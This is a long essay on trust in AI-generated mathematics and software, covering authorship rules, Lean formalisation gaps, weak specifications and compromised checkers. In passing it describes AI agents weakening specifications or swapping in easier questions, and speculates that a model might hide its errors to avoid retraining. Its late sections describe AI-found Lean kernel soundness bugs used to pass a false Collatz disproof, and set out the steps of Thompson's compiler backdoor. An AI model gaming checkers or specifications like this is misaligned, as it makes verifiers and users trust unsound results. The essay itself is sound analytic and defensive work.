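### What journals require of authors

Academic publishers already apply a rule of this kind. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. One author should also remain available after publication to respond to criticism. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it holds people responsible for anything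 they submit that AI helped to produce. ICMJE (2026) has since expanded its guidance on AI in a new section, *Use of AI by Authors*, which keeps the rule.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in many subjects, also points out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement (COPE 2023). The American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted COPE's statement, according to the AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* accepts that an AI system might explain how it produced an article, but holds that the system lacks moral responsibility.

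Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers, but replies that many human authors can't either. A statistician may contribute the analysis to a medical trial without understanding the hypothesis. In some large collaborations nobody understands every part well enough to vouch for the whole. Levy thinks that journals have three options:

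- They could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce the requirement strictly, and many people who now count as authors would lose that status.
- They could hold each author accountable only for her own contribution. Most human authors would keep their status, and AI systems would still not qualify.

The last option changes current practice least, but if a machine wrote the central argument, nobody would answer for it, even though every human author could answer for her own part. ICMJE and COPE avoid this by making the human authors responsible for the machine's part as well, whether or not they can explain it.

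Levy also notes a possible weaker reading of ICMJE's fourth condition, under which an author need only ensure that someone investigates any question about the paper's accuracy. A research coordinator could promise that without understanding the paper, and so could a company that sold machine-made proofs. Readers would have someone to write to, though that person might only run the same checker again.

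ICMJE leaves authors to decide who qualifies for authorship, so editors mostly have to take their word for it. Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, goes further than ICMJE in his title, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave nobody to blame. People normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if she knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. If an ordinary machine fails, people can blame the manufacturer for a bad design or the operator for ignoring the instructions. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which the manufacturer cannot fully predict and the operator cannot fully control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept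 a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms.

Suppose an AI agent writes a billing program that overcharges a thousand customers. The company that trained the agent never saw the program, and the shopkeeper who asked for it couldn't read it. Neither knew about the error. But the shopkeeper knew that nobody had read the program, and she could have tried it on last month's bills first. Since it was entirely her decision to use the program, her customers can blame her for carelessness, if not for the error itself.

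For this reason the gap is narrower for proofs and programs than for robots. A robot may act before anyone can intervene, but people can examine a finished file for as long as they want before using it. Some gap remains, because if the shopkeeper tested the program as thoroughly as any sensible person would and it still overcharged people, there may be nobody to blame.

López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, proposes conditions that would keep such a gap out of mathematics. When people and machines produce a result together, he counts it as governed by people only if:

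1. others can inspect the route from sources, model output and human decisions to the result;
2. at least one identified person can reconstruct the decisive reasoning;
3. the people in charge can diagnose an error and work out what else it affects;
4. they have the power to stop or withdraw the result;
5. they publicly endorse only what they are competent to judge.

A team may divide this knowledge among its members. But in López-Corona's account, a person who signs a result and cannot reconstruct its main steps is only a ceremonial overseer. Alpöge could withdraw his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he could not have met the second condition when he released it. López-Corona has designed an audit to test whether a team understands its result, though he says nobody has validated the audit yet.

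These are reasonable conditions for calling a result human mathematics, but they are less convincing as conditions for using it, because a proof can pass every correctness check and still fail the second condition.

### Two identical papers

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what readers lose when they learn that a machine wrote a paper. In September 2026 a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. While reading it, he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the end disclosed some AI help but was too vague to settle the matter. He felt he should hold the paper to a different standard from one written without AI a year earlier, although he did not feel deceived and doubts about its correctness did not explain his unease.

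Hadari and Koberda then imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. They argue that the papers differ in what they show about the person who submitted them. Readers used to presume that anyone who wrote out a proof had worked through its ideas, but they can't presume this when they know a machine wrote it. Including a good explanation doesn't help, because the machine could have written that too.

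It was never entirely safe to presume that an author understood her own paper. As Hadari and Koberda point out, a person can write a paper by careful but mechanical calculation, with little idea of what it means. Another person may study a machine's result until she understands it deeply and can explain why it matters. Learning that a machine produced the result removes one piece of evidence that the submitter understands it, but other evidence can replace it, such as how well she answers questions at a seminar.

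Whether the source should also affect a reader's confidence in the theorem depends on how much she checks. If the proof has 50 steps and she works through all of them, she has nearly the same grounds for believing it whether a person or a machine wrote it. If she checks only ten, the source still matters for the other 40. A human author may have worried about those steps for months and would probably have noticed some kinds of mistake. But if the machine makes fewer errors in proofs of this sort than mathematicians do, learning that it wrote the paper should make the reader more confident.

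In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) argue that a theorem is worth the same whether it came from pencil and paper or from an AI system, but that its authors must understand it well enough to explain, defend and correct it. They had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro prove five new results about Banach spaces, which often have infinitely many dimensions, and then checked and edited the proofs.

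The system found two different proofs of one of Acuaviva and Acuaviva's theorems. The two mathematicians had fully checked only one proof, so they printed that one and put the other on the project's website. Readers therefore know which proof the mathematicians were prepared to defend, which they could not have learned from either text alone.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva also warn that authors will hide their use of AI if admitting it means losing credit. Early-career researchers have the most to lose, since one good theorem can affect whether they get a job. Readers then could not tell which of the two identical papers they were reading.

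### Three artifacts without a known author

People have sometimes accepted a proof or program without knowing who wrote it. In 2011 someone on 4chan, a message board where most users post anonymously, asked how many episodes a viewer would have to watch to see a 14-episode television series in every possible order, if the orders could overlap. Mathematicians call a string that contains every ordering of its symbols a *superpermutation*. With three symbols, 123121321 contains all six orderings, and no shorter string does.

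An anonymous user replied with a proof that a superpermutation of n symbols has length at least

n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3,

where n! is the number of orderings of n symbols. The argument counts wasted symbols:

1. The first ordering takes n symbols, and each later symbol can complete at most one new ordering. The string therefore has at least n! + n − 1 symbols.
2. After 123, the only next symbol that immediately gives another ordering is 1, which gives 231. This is a rotation of 123. The orderings fall into (n − 1)! groups of rotations, and when the last ordering in a group has appeared, the next symbol cannot give a new one. At least (n − 1)! − 1 symbols are therefore wasted, since only one group can finish at the very end.
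3. A similar argument about larger groups adds at least (n − 2)! − 1 more wasted symbols.

To see 14 episodes in every possible order, a viewer would have to watch at least 93,884,313,611 episodes. Few mathematicians knew of the proof of this minimum until 2018, when Robin Houston drew attention to it. He, Jay Pantone and Vince Vatter checked the argument and wrote it up as a paper, with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author.

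Bitcoin's users had money at stake in August 2010, when somebody exploited a flaw in the program to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the design allowed for only 21 million. Nakamoto and other programmers released a fix within hours. Nakamoto withdrew the following year, but Gavin Andresen and other named programmers, who were already working on the code, continued to maintain it.

TrueCrypt was a free program for encrypting disks, first released in 2004 by developers who never identified themselves. In 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security specialist Kenneth White raised money from the public for an audit. Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet, then a student at Concordia University in Montreal, showed that he could rebuild the Windows program from its published code. This mattered because the auditors would read the code, but most people downloaded the finished program.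 In their first report, in April 2014, the auditors listed weaknesses but found no sign of a backdoor.

A month later the developers abandoned TrueCrypt and warned that it might contain unfixed security problems. They did not say which problems, and users had no one to ask. A second report, in 2015, again found no deliberate backdoor. Later that year James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, found two flaws in the Windows version that the auditors had missed. Mounir Idrassi fixed them in VeraCrypt, a successor to TrueCrypt that he maintains under his own name.

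Someone who thinks artifacts need accountable people can reply that each of these artifacts eventually got some. The reply works best for Bitcoin, because a payment system needs constant repair and named programmers took over that job from Nakamoto. But having named maintainers did not guarantee careful work. A change they made in 2016 led to a flaw that could have let people create extra bitcoins, and the programmer who reported it two years later used a pseudonym, awemany.

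The reply succeeds only partly for TrueCrypt. The auditors answered for their reports but had no duty to repair the program. VeraCrypt's users gained a maintainer, but people who kept using TrueCrypt after May 2014 had no one to maintain it.

The reply accounts for how the superpermutation proof entered the literature, but not for why it was believable. Houston, Pantone and Vatter can now explain the proof and correct it. But anyone who worked through the post in 2011 would already have had good reason to believe the theorem, seven years before anyone put their name to the proof.

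All three artifacts were also short or important enough for people to read. A named mathematician can read a message-board post and take responsibility for it in a few days, but she can't do that for 17 million lines of Lean in the same way.

### Whether a promise adds evidence

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that an assurance by itself gives no evidence. Suppose a mathematician tells a colleague that a lemma is true, and a stranger overhears. Both listeners know equally well how competent she is. If the lemma is false, only the colleague can complain that she misled him, but it is hard to see why his belief was any better supported than the stranger's.

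Defenders of the assurance view have partly met this objection by adding conditions. Moran allows that an assurance's power to give a good reason depends on circumstances, such as whether the speaker knows what she is talking about. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, argues that tellings give reasons because people trust them, and that the same logic covers beliefs based on evidence. On his account, the hearer's justification rests on presumptions, which must be true to connect the hearer's belief with the truth. These conditions are sensible, since a crank can sincerely give his word for a hopeless proof. But they mean that an assurance gives little reason for belief unless the speaker is reliable, and people can look for reliability in a machine too.

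Answerability can still produce evidence indirectly, because an author who stands to lose from an error has a reason to check her work before she signs it. The strength of that reason depends on how likely others are to find the error. Suppose a week of checking costs her $2,000 worth of time and lowers the chance of a serious error by 10 percentage points. If an error would cost her $50,000 in lost work and was certain to be discovered, checking would save her $5,000 on average. If people would discover only one error in ten, checking would save her $500 on average, so the threat of blame would not give her enough reason to spend the $2,000.

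The incentive is therefore weakest in long technical work that nobody else examines, which is where readers most need it. Voevodsky's errors remained for years in papers he had strong reason to get right.

Answerability matters more for programs than for theorems. A proven theorem stays true, so once people have checked the proof thoroughly, the author's promise adds almost nothing to the case for believing it. A program may have to run next year on different machines and resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet. People who depend on it need to know that it will keep working, and a maintainer's commitment to repair it is direct evidence that it will.

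### Philosophers who accept testimony from machines

Lackey's own account of testimony is more favourable to machines, although she developed it for people. In one of her examples, a schoolteacher privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because it is her job. Her pupils learn that the theory is true from someone who doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's words are reliable, which is also the test that Marchal and colleagues favour for AI systems. However, the teacher can still lose her job, so the example removes the speaker's belief without removing her accountability.

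Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed a category called quasi-testimony. They accept that a machine can assert something under certain conditions, but hold that it still differs from a human speaker. When they wrote in 2020, one difference was that machines could speak sensibly only in the contexts people had programmed them for. Language models have largely removed that difference. Another difference, that a human speaker has moral worth, doesn't depend on how well a machine talks.

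In later work on conversational AI, Freiman argued that the beliefs people acquire from such systems are based on neither testimony nor instrument readings. A user has to interpret a thermometer's reading, whereas a chatbot answers in sentences, as a person would. But a chatbot cannot take responsibility for its answers, so Freiman calls the resulting beliefs technology-based. The advantage of this category is that people can ask what justifies such a belief without first deciding whether a chatbot is more like a witness or a gauge. The category alone does not settle what justifies these beliefs, and any answer will probably draw on checks and track records.

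Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that a machine can be the author of a message while law or convention makes someone else responsible for it, much as a company answers for what its spokesman says. If this works, Hinchman's hearer would still have somebody to complain to, though not the message's author.

### Whether anyone can punish a model

A developer can retrain a model that has produced bad work, or withdraw it from use. Retraining may stop the model from repeating a mistake, and withdrawal stops it from producing more bad work. Either can protect later users as effectively as a journal's ban on a dishonest author does, but neither compensates anyone for the harm already done.

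Whether a model can be deterred is more doubtful. A mathematician checks her proof because she wants to avoid the embarrassment of an error. Training also uses rewards and penalties, and it can make a model more careful, but it does so by changing the model after its mistakes, and the model need not fear making more. If a model did foresee retraining and want to avoid it, it would have a reason to hide its errors as well as to prevent them. People are also tempted to hide errors, which is why penalties work badly on anyone whose errors are hard to find.

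It is also unclear what the penalty would fall on. Thousands of copies of a model may run at once, and the one that wrote a faulty program may have stopped running minutes later. By the time anyone finds the fault, the developer may have replaced the model with a new version that did not write the program.

Withdrawing a faulty model can be more useful as a recall than as a punishment. If people record each artifact's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and which process produced it, they can find and recheck everything the model wrote. Car manufacturers do something similar when they discover a bad batch of brakes. People seldom recheck a human author's work so thoroughly after a single error.

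A recall is expensive, and the company that developed the model bears much of the cost in repairs and lost sales. A company that expects this cost has a reason to test its models more thoroughly before releasing them. The penalty therefore deters the company rather than the model, and the company could already make commitments and lose money.

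## Whether the thing that was checked says what its readers think

A developer that recalls a model's proofs can recheck them all in Lean, but Lean will not detect a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel checks each proof against its formal statement, and a person still has to judge whether the statement means what it should. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, describes that match between statement and intended meaning as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. People who think a mechanical check is enough can accept this and reply that reading a statement takes far less work than reading its proof. The strength of that reply depends on how long the statement is and whether anyone has read it.

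Even one line can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. On his blog, Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be well formed. Anthropic's version, which Asher reproduces, avoids the mistake by assuming that a, b and c are greater than zero.

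Buzzard's version could do little harm because it was false, and nobody can prove a false statement if Lean's rules and kernel are sound. An AI system that tried to prove it would fail or find the counterexample, and someone would notice the mistake. The dangerous mistakes change a statement's meaning but leave it true.

### Proofs of a different statement

In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described a case in which an AI system proved the wrong inequality (Tao 2026, *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*). A project on prime numbers needed a certain inequality, and AlphaProof, which writes Lean proofs, very quickly proved a formal version of it. That version contained n^(3/2), but Lean had treated 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, which drops the remainder and gives 1, so n^(3/2) meant n. When n is 100, the intended value is 1,000 and the formal one is 100. A coding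 assistant had translated the inequality into Lean, and Tao thought the fault was probably his own for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

Lean's default values can cause similar trouble. Bastounis and colleagues consider the least natural number n for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A careful reader would object that n is undefined. But Lean's function for finding the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it will compile, with n equal to 0. Lean will then accept proofs about 1/(n + 1), which the original text leaves undefined.

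A formal statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper that comes with it. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. One of the papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes there is the same gap in the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about describing shapes algebraically.

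OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished when the company published them. The 38 cases, 13 per cent of the total, show that a paper can come with checked Lean code even though no computer has checked its main result. The percentage isn't an error rate, because these papers may well be right and, for many of the others, nobody had yet run all of the tests that Buzzard recommends, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

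### Definitions that few people have read

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, but stating the classification of finite simple groups requires a definition of every group on its list. According to Buzzard, the file with Axiom's final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI systems. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

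At 50 lines to a page, the 5,600 lines of technical definitions would fill about 112 pages, and the 43.1 million lines of the proof would fill 862,000. The mechanical check has therefore removed nearly all of the reading. But reading the definitions is still a serious job, and an error in one of them could change the theorem while leaving the proof valid.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. If a slip in the definition of one sporadic group had produced some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it with a sound kernel. This is a good argument against mistakes that leave a group out, but it does not work against mistakes that let too much in. If one entry were so badly defined that every finite group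 matched it, the statement would be true and easy to prove, but worthless.

The same argument is weaker for an open problem. Someone has proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a collection that Google DeepMind maintains. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the objects in the conjecture. If an AI system proved or disproved this statement, the result might settle the conjecture, or an error in those lines might have turned the statement into a different, much easier one.

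### The written proof and the formal one

Readers may also assume that a checked Lean proof confirms the written proof published with it, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that it may provide no evidence about the written proof. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the formal statement is fixed, and an AI system uses a written proof to guide it to a formal proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system must translate every definition, lemma and argument faithfully. Success at the first task is easy to recognise, but it does not show that the system has done the second.

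Their simplest example is a claim about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since p(0) is 1 and the factorised version gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and when x is at least −1 neither factor is negative. They asked ChatGPT to turn the bad proof into Lean code that compiles, and it produced a correct proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the written argument would have believed a false factorisation.

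Their explanation is that such a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop rewards following the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

They then looked at OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI published both a paper and the code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

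Lemma 8.6 of the paper solves an equation in which some function F is known and the solution's derivative in a fixed direction has to equal F. It says that if the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, then so are the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. The difference comes from the way each proof adds up waves:

1. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the wave with frequency k is at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
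2. Solving the equation can multiply that wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ.
3. This leaves at most about 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite.
4. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and adds up terms of about 1/|k|⁴ instead.

The Lean version assumes more about F, so it is a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound that involves the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of a certain velocity in a limited region, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that velocity varies. The Lean proof also uses a different method, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

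Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. Their finding matters to people who use the paper's other results. A mathematician who borrows Lemma 8.6 for her own work will be relying on a bound that the Lean theorem does not establish. She can still check the paper's argument herself, and in this case it is short.

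Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, replies that the mismatches are unsurprising, because the Lean code is the proof and the paper is an explanation that an AI system wrote afterwards. He read the paper's 166 pages twice and found the ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in places. If he is right that the code came first, OpenAI's system translated from Lean into English. Bastounis and colleagues had already anticipated this possibility and argued that translating in that direction needs just as much checking.

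People need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are a small part of the roughly 423,500 lines of Lean. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects it, whatever misunderstanding produced it. Villatoro also thinks that people must check every line, since a conceptual error in any of them would destroy the proof, but that is much too pessimistic.

Formalisation can test a written argument when the people doing it intend it to. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal version of one of his proofs to check whether it was correct, and a team led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022. Axiom's list of departures from the published classification is another example.

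### A theorem about perfect translators

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem and present the Navier–Stokes mismatches as a demonstration of its effect, but the theorem and the mismatches are better considered separately.

The theorem is about definitions like "the least n for which this equation has no solution", where the equation sets a polynomial in n and at least nine other variables equal to zero. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always determine whether such an n exists, even with an imaginary oracle for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. They get an endless series of harder problems by replacing "has no solution" with more complicated conditions. A translator would have to solve all of these problems to always either translate a text faithfully or report correctly that it has no faithful translation.

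When an author writes "the least n such that", a careful reader asks for a proof that such an n exists, though no mathematician could settle every question of this kind. A translating system can also ask for a proof, add the existence of n as an explicit assumption, or decline to translate the passage. Similarly, nobody can write a program that solves the halting problem, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but we can infer very little from it about how often a good one will go wrong on ordinary papers.

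The theorem and the Navier–Stokes mismatches don't depend on each other. Both versions of Lemma 8.6 are clear, and swapping m + 4 for m + 5 involved no ambiguity.

### Specifications that useless programs meet

Somebody has to write down what a piece of software is for, and it is easy to leave something out. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists, and the specification says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so a verifier that accepts the program is working correctly. The table shows what happens when the input is 3, 1, 3 and the customer adds one requirement at a time.

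| Requirement added | Useless program that meets all the requirements so far | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it comes from the input | Repeats the smallest item | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input appears in it | Lists each different item once, then fills up with copies of the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
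| Each item appears as often as in the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last requirement forces the program to rearrange the input. It also makes the second, third and fourth requirements unnecessary, so the right specification is shorter than some of the wrong ones. Someone reading the fourth version quickly could easily think it was complete.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already objected that no proof can cover the step from an informal idea to a specification. AI agents add another problem, because a weak specification is usually easier to meet. Philipp lists several threats to his own system, including that an agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial. Jones describes the same problem in mathematics in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, where a language model may replace a question with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. He prefers models that display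 their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

Philipp's tools stop agents from changing a specification after its review, but a bad specification can still pass. So other agents search for counterexamples during the review, and each one they find becomes a permanent test case that the checker must reject.

These cases show how a specification can fail, but not how often AI systems write bad ones. One could measure this directly by testing each AI-written specification on programs with known faults, such as the four useless ones in the table, and counting how many it accepts. The test should also include correct programs, because otherwise a specification that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

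### Ways to close the gap

Mathlib, a widely used library, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales, and human experts check what goes into it. If a definition is wrong, somebody will probably find that a familiar theorem about it can't be proved. A short statement built from Mathlib's definitions is therefore much safer than one that relies on 10,000 lines of new definitions. But a correct definition can still be used in the wrong place. In Tao's inequality, Lean's division of natural numbers worked as designed, but it was used where division of real numbers was needed.

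AI systems now produce libraries faster than people can review them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of about 16 million lines, more than six times the size of Mathlib, based on a 7,500-page reference work in algebraic geometry. Each declaration links to the passage it comes from, but someone still has to compare the two. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to formalising mathematics on this scale but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

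Hales counts Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks into Lean among the milestones of 2026, but several Lean users who examined the code were scathing. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

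A stronger test is to have two groups write the formal statement separately, and then to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. The kernel can check that proof, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the versions match. Both groups could still easily make the same mistake with 3/2, but they are unlikely to make the same one in a long definition.

This could be done for much of the classification. Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves that each group is simple and has the right number of elements. If someone proved that each of these groups has the same structure as its namesake in Tau Ceti, that would show that those entries neither leave a group out nor let too much in. Eleven sporadic groups would remain, including the largest, the Monster.

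For most papers, the practical safeguard is an author who can read Lean. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, say that learning to read statements takes far less time than learning to write proofs. They taught colleagues with a game in which a language model translated a theorem twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. The same game could measure how well reviewers catch errors. If they caught 95 of 100 planted errors, readers could have a good deal of confidence in a statement that passed their review, provided real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones.

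Strangers' claims are harder to judge. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, noticed that hobbyists and some cranks had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. A reader who knows the subject can dismiss many such claims by reading only the statement, which is much easier than looking for the mistake in a long manuscript.

Mathematicians largely agree about what Fermat's Last Theorem means, so they can settle whether a formal version has the same meaning. A customer, however, may not know exactly what she wants from a billing program until she sees it produce a wrong bill. Reviewers can compare the specification with her request, and tests can show her what the specification allows. But if she forgot to mention refunds, two independent teams working from her instructions may both leave them out.

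## Whether checkers can be trusted when machines write and attack them

Even if the customer remembered to specify everything, including refunds, she still depends on a program to check her billing software against the specification, and other programs built that checker. If one of them was corrupt, the checker could pass bad software even though its own code looks faultless. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how this could happen in his Turing Award lecture.

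### A corrupt compiler with clean source code

A compiler turns the *source code* that programmers write into an *executable*, the file that a computer runs. The compiler is also a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself. Thompson (1984) pointed out in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that one version can therefore pass something to the next that no longer appears in any source code.

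His harmless example is a symbol, \v, that stands for character number 11. Programmers have to write the number 11 in the compiler's source code once, to define \v. After they have built a new compiler from that code, they can replace the number with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v as 11. The number no longer appears in the source code, but each compiler still inserts it into the next compiler it builds.

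An attacker can use the same trick:

1. He changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the program that logs users in and translates it wrongly. The resulting login program accepts each user's password, and also one that the attacker knows.
2. He adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes into the translation.
3. He builds a compiler from this code, installs it and restores the original source code.

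The source code of the compiler and the login program now has nothing wrong in it, but anyone who rebuilds the compiler will use the corrupt one to do it and get another corrupt one.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. This is close to the view that someone must answer for a program or proof. But hardly anyone could name everyone behind the tools used to build a modern program, and xz's users were harmed because its maintainer trusted the wrong person.

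### Compiling with a second compiler

Henry Spencer posted a better defence in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler (2009) worked it out in detail in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is a compiler that may be corrupt, S is its source code, and A's makers say they built it by compiling S with a copy of A. The test needs an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but if T is honest, B does what S says.
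2. Compile S again, this time with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, then A and B both behave as S specifies, so they produce the same output when they compile S. C should therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, C will lack them and differ from A.

T can be slow, faulty or even malicious, as long as no fault or malicious code in it affects this one job. Wheeler wrote a formal proof that the method works under stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one he knew was corrupt. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code. The compiler must also always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler found that many organisations don't keep good enough records to rebuild their own compilers exactly.

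T could also have been tampered with, so the method can't rule out tampering. But to go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Cautious users can repeat the test with other compilers, including an unpublished one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The same problem came up in mathematics. On 22 July 2026, Lean released a fix for a fault in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A hostile program running alongside the kernel could have used the fault to get any statement accepted.

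Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. He had used AI to produce it. The conjecture is about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found one that does not. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's file, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, Rust.

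The disproof was worthless because it relied on a fault in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan identified the fault on 28 July and reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers produced a repair within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

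The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions. The part of Lean that ordinary users write in does check it, so users were unlikely to hit the fault by accident. The false disproof bypassed that check by sending its definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting code that can do this. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls the suggestion misguided, because an attacker can reach the kernel in other ways and the kernel must reject bad input wherever it comes from.

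Nanoda, Bailey's checker, did not have this fault, but it left out a different check. The disproof exploited both omissions by including a piece that Lean's kernel never examined and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

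De Moura expected more cases of this kind. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote in a comment that Openwall (2026) quotes. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. That record now looks less impressive, since nobody had AI systems to search the kernel for bugs.

### The bug hunt in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers look for more faults, using an AI system specialised in security. It found several other mistakes in the kernel, all of which Nanoda caught. On 10 August Lean listed 12 changes that repaired or strengthened the kernel. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking suspicious proofs. Two of the changes, including the repair for the Collatz fault, closed gaps that could also defeat comparator when people ran it without an outside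 checker.

The faults repaired later were more worrying. The Lean project describes one that allowed another false proof, which nanoda also accepted. Another was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could have used it to prove "False" even if the kernel followed every rule of logic correctly.

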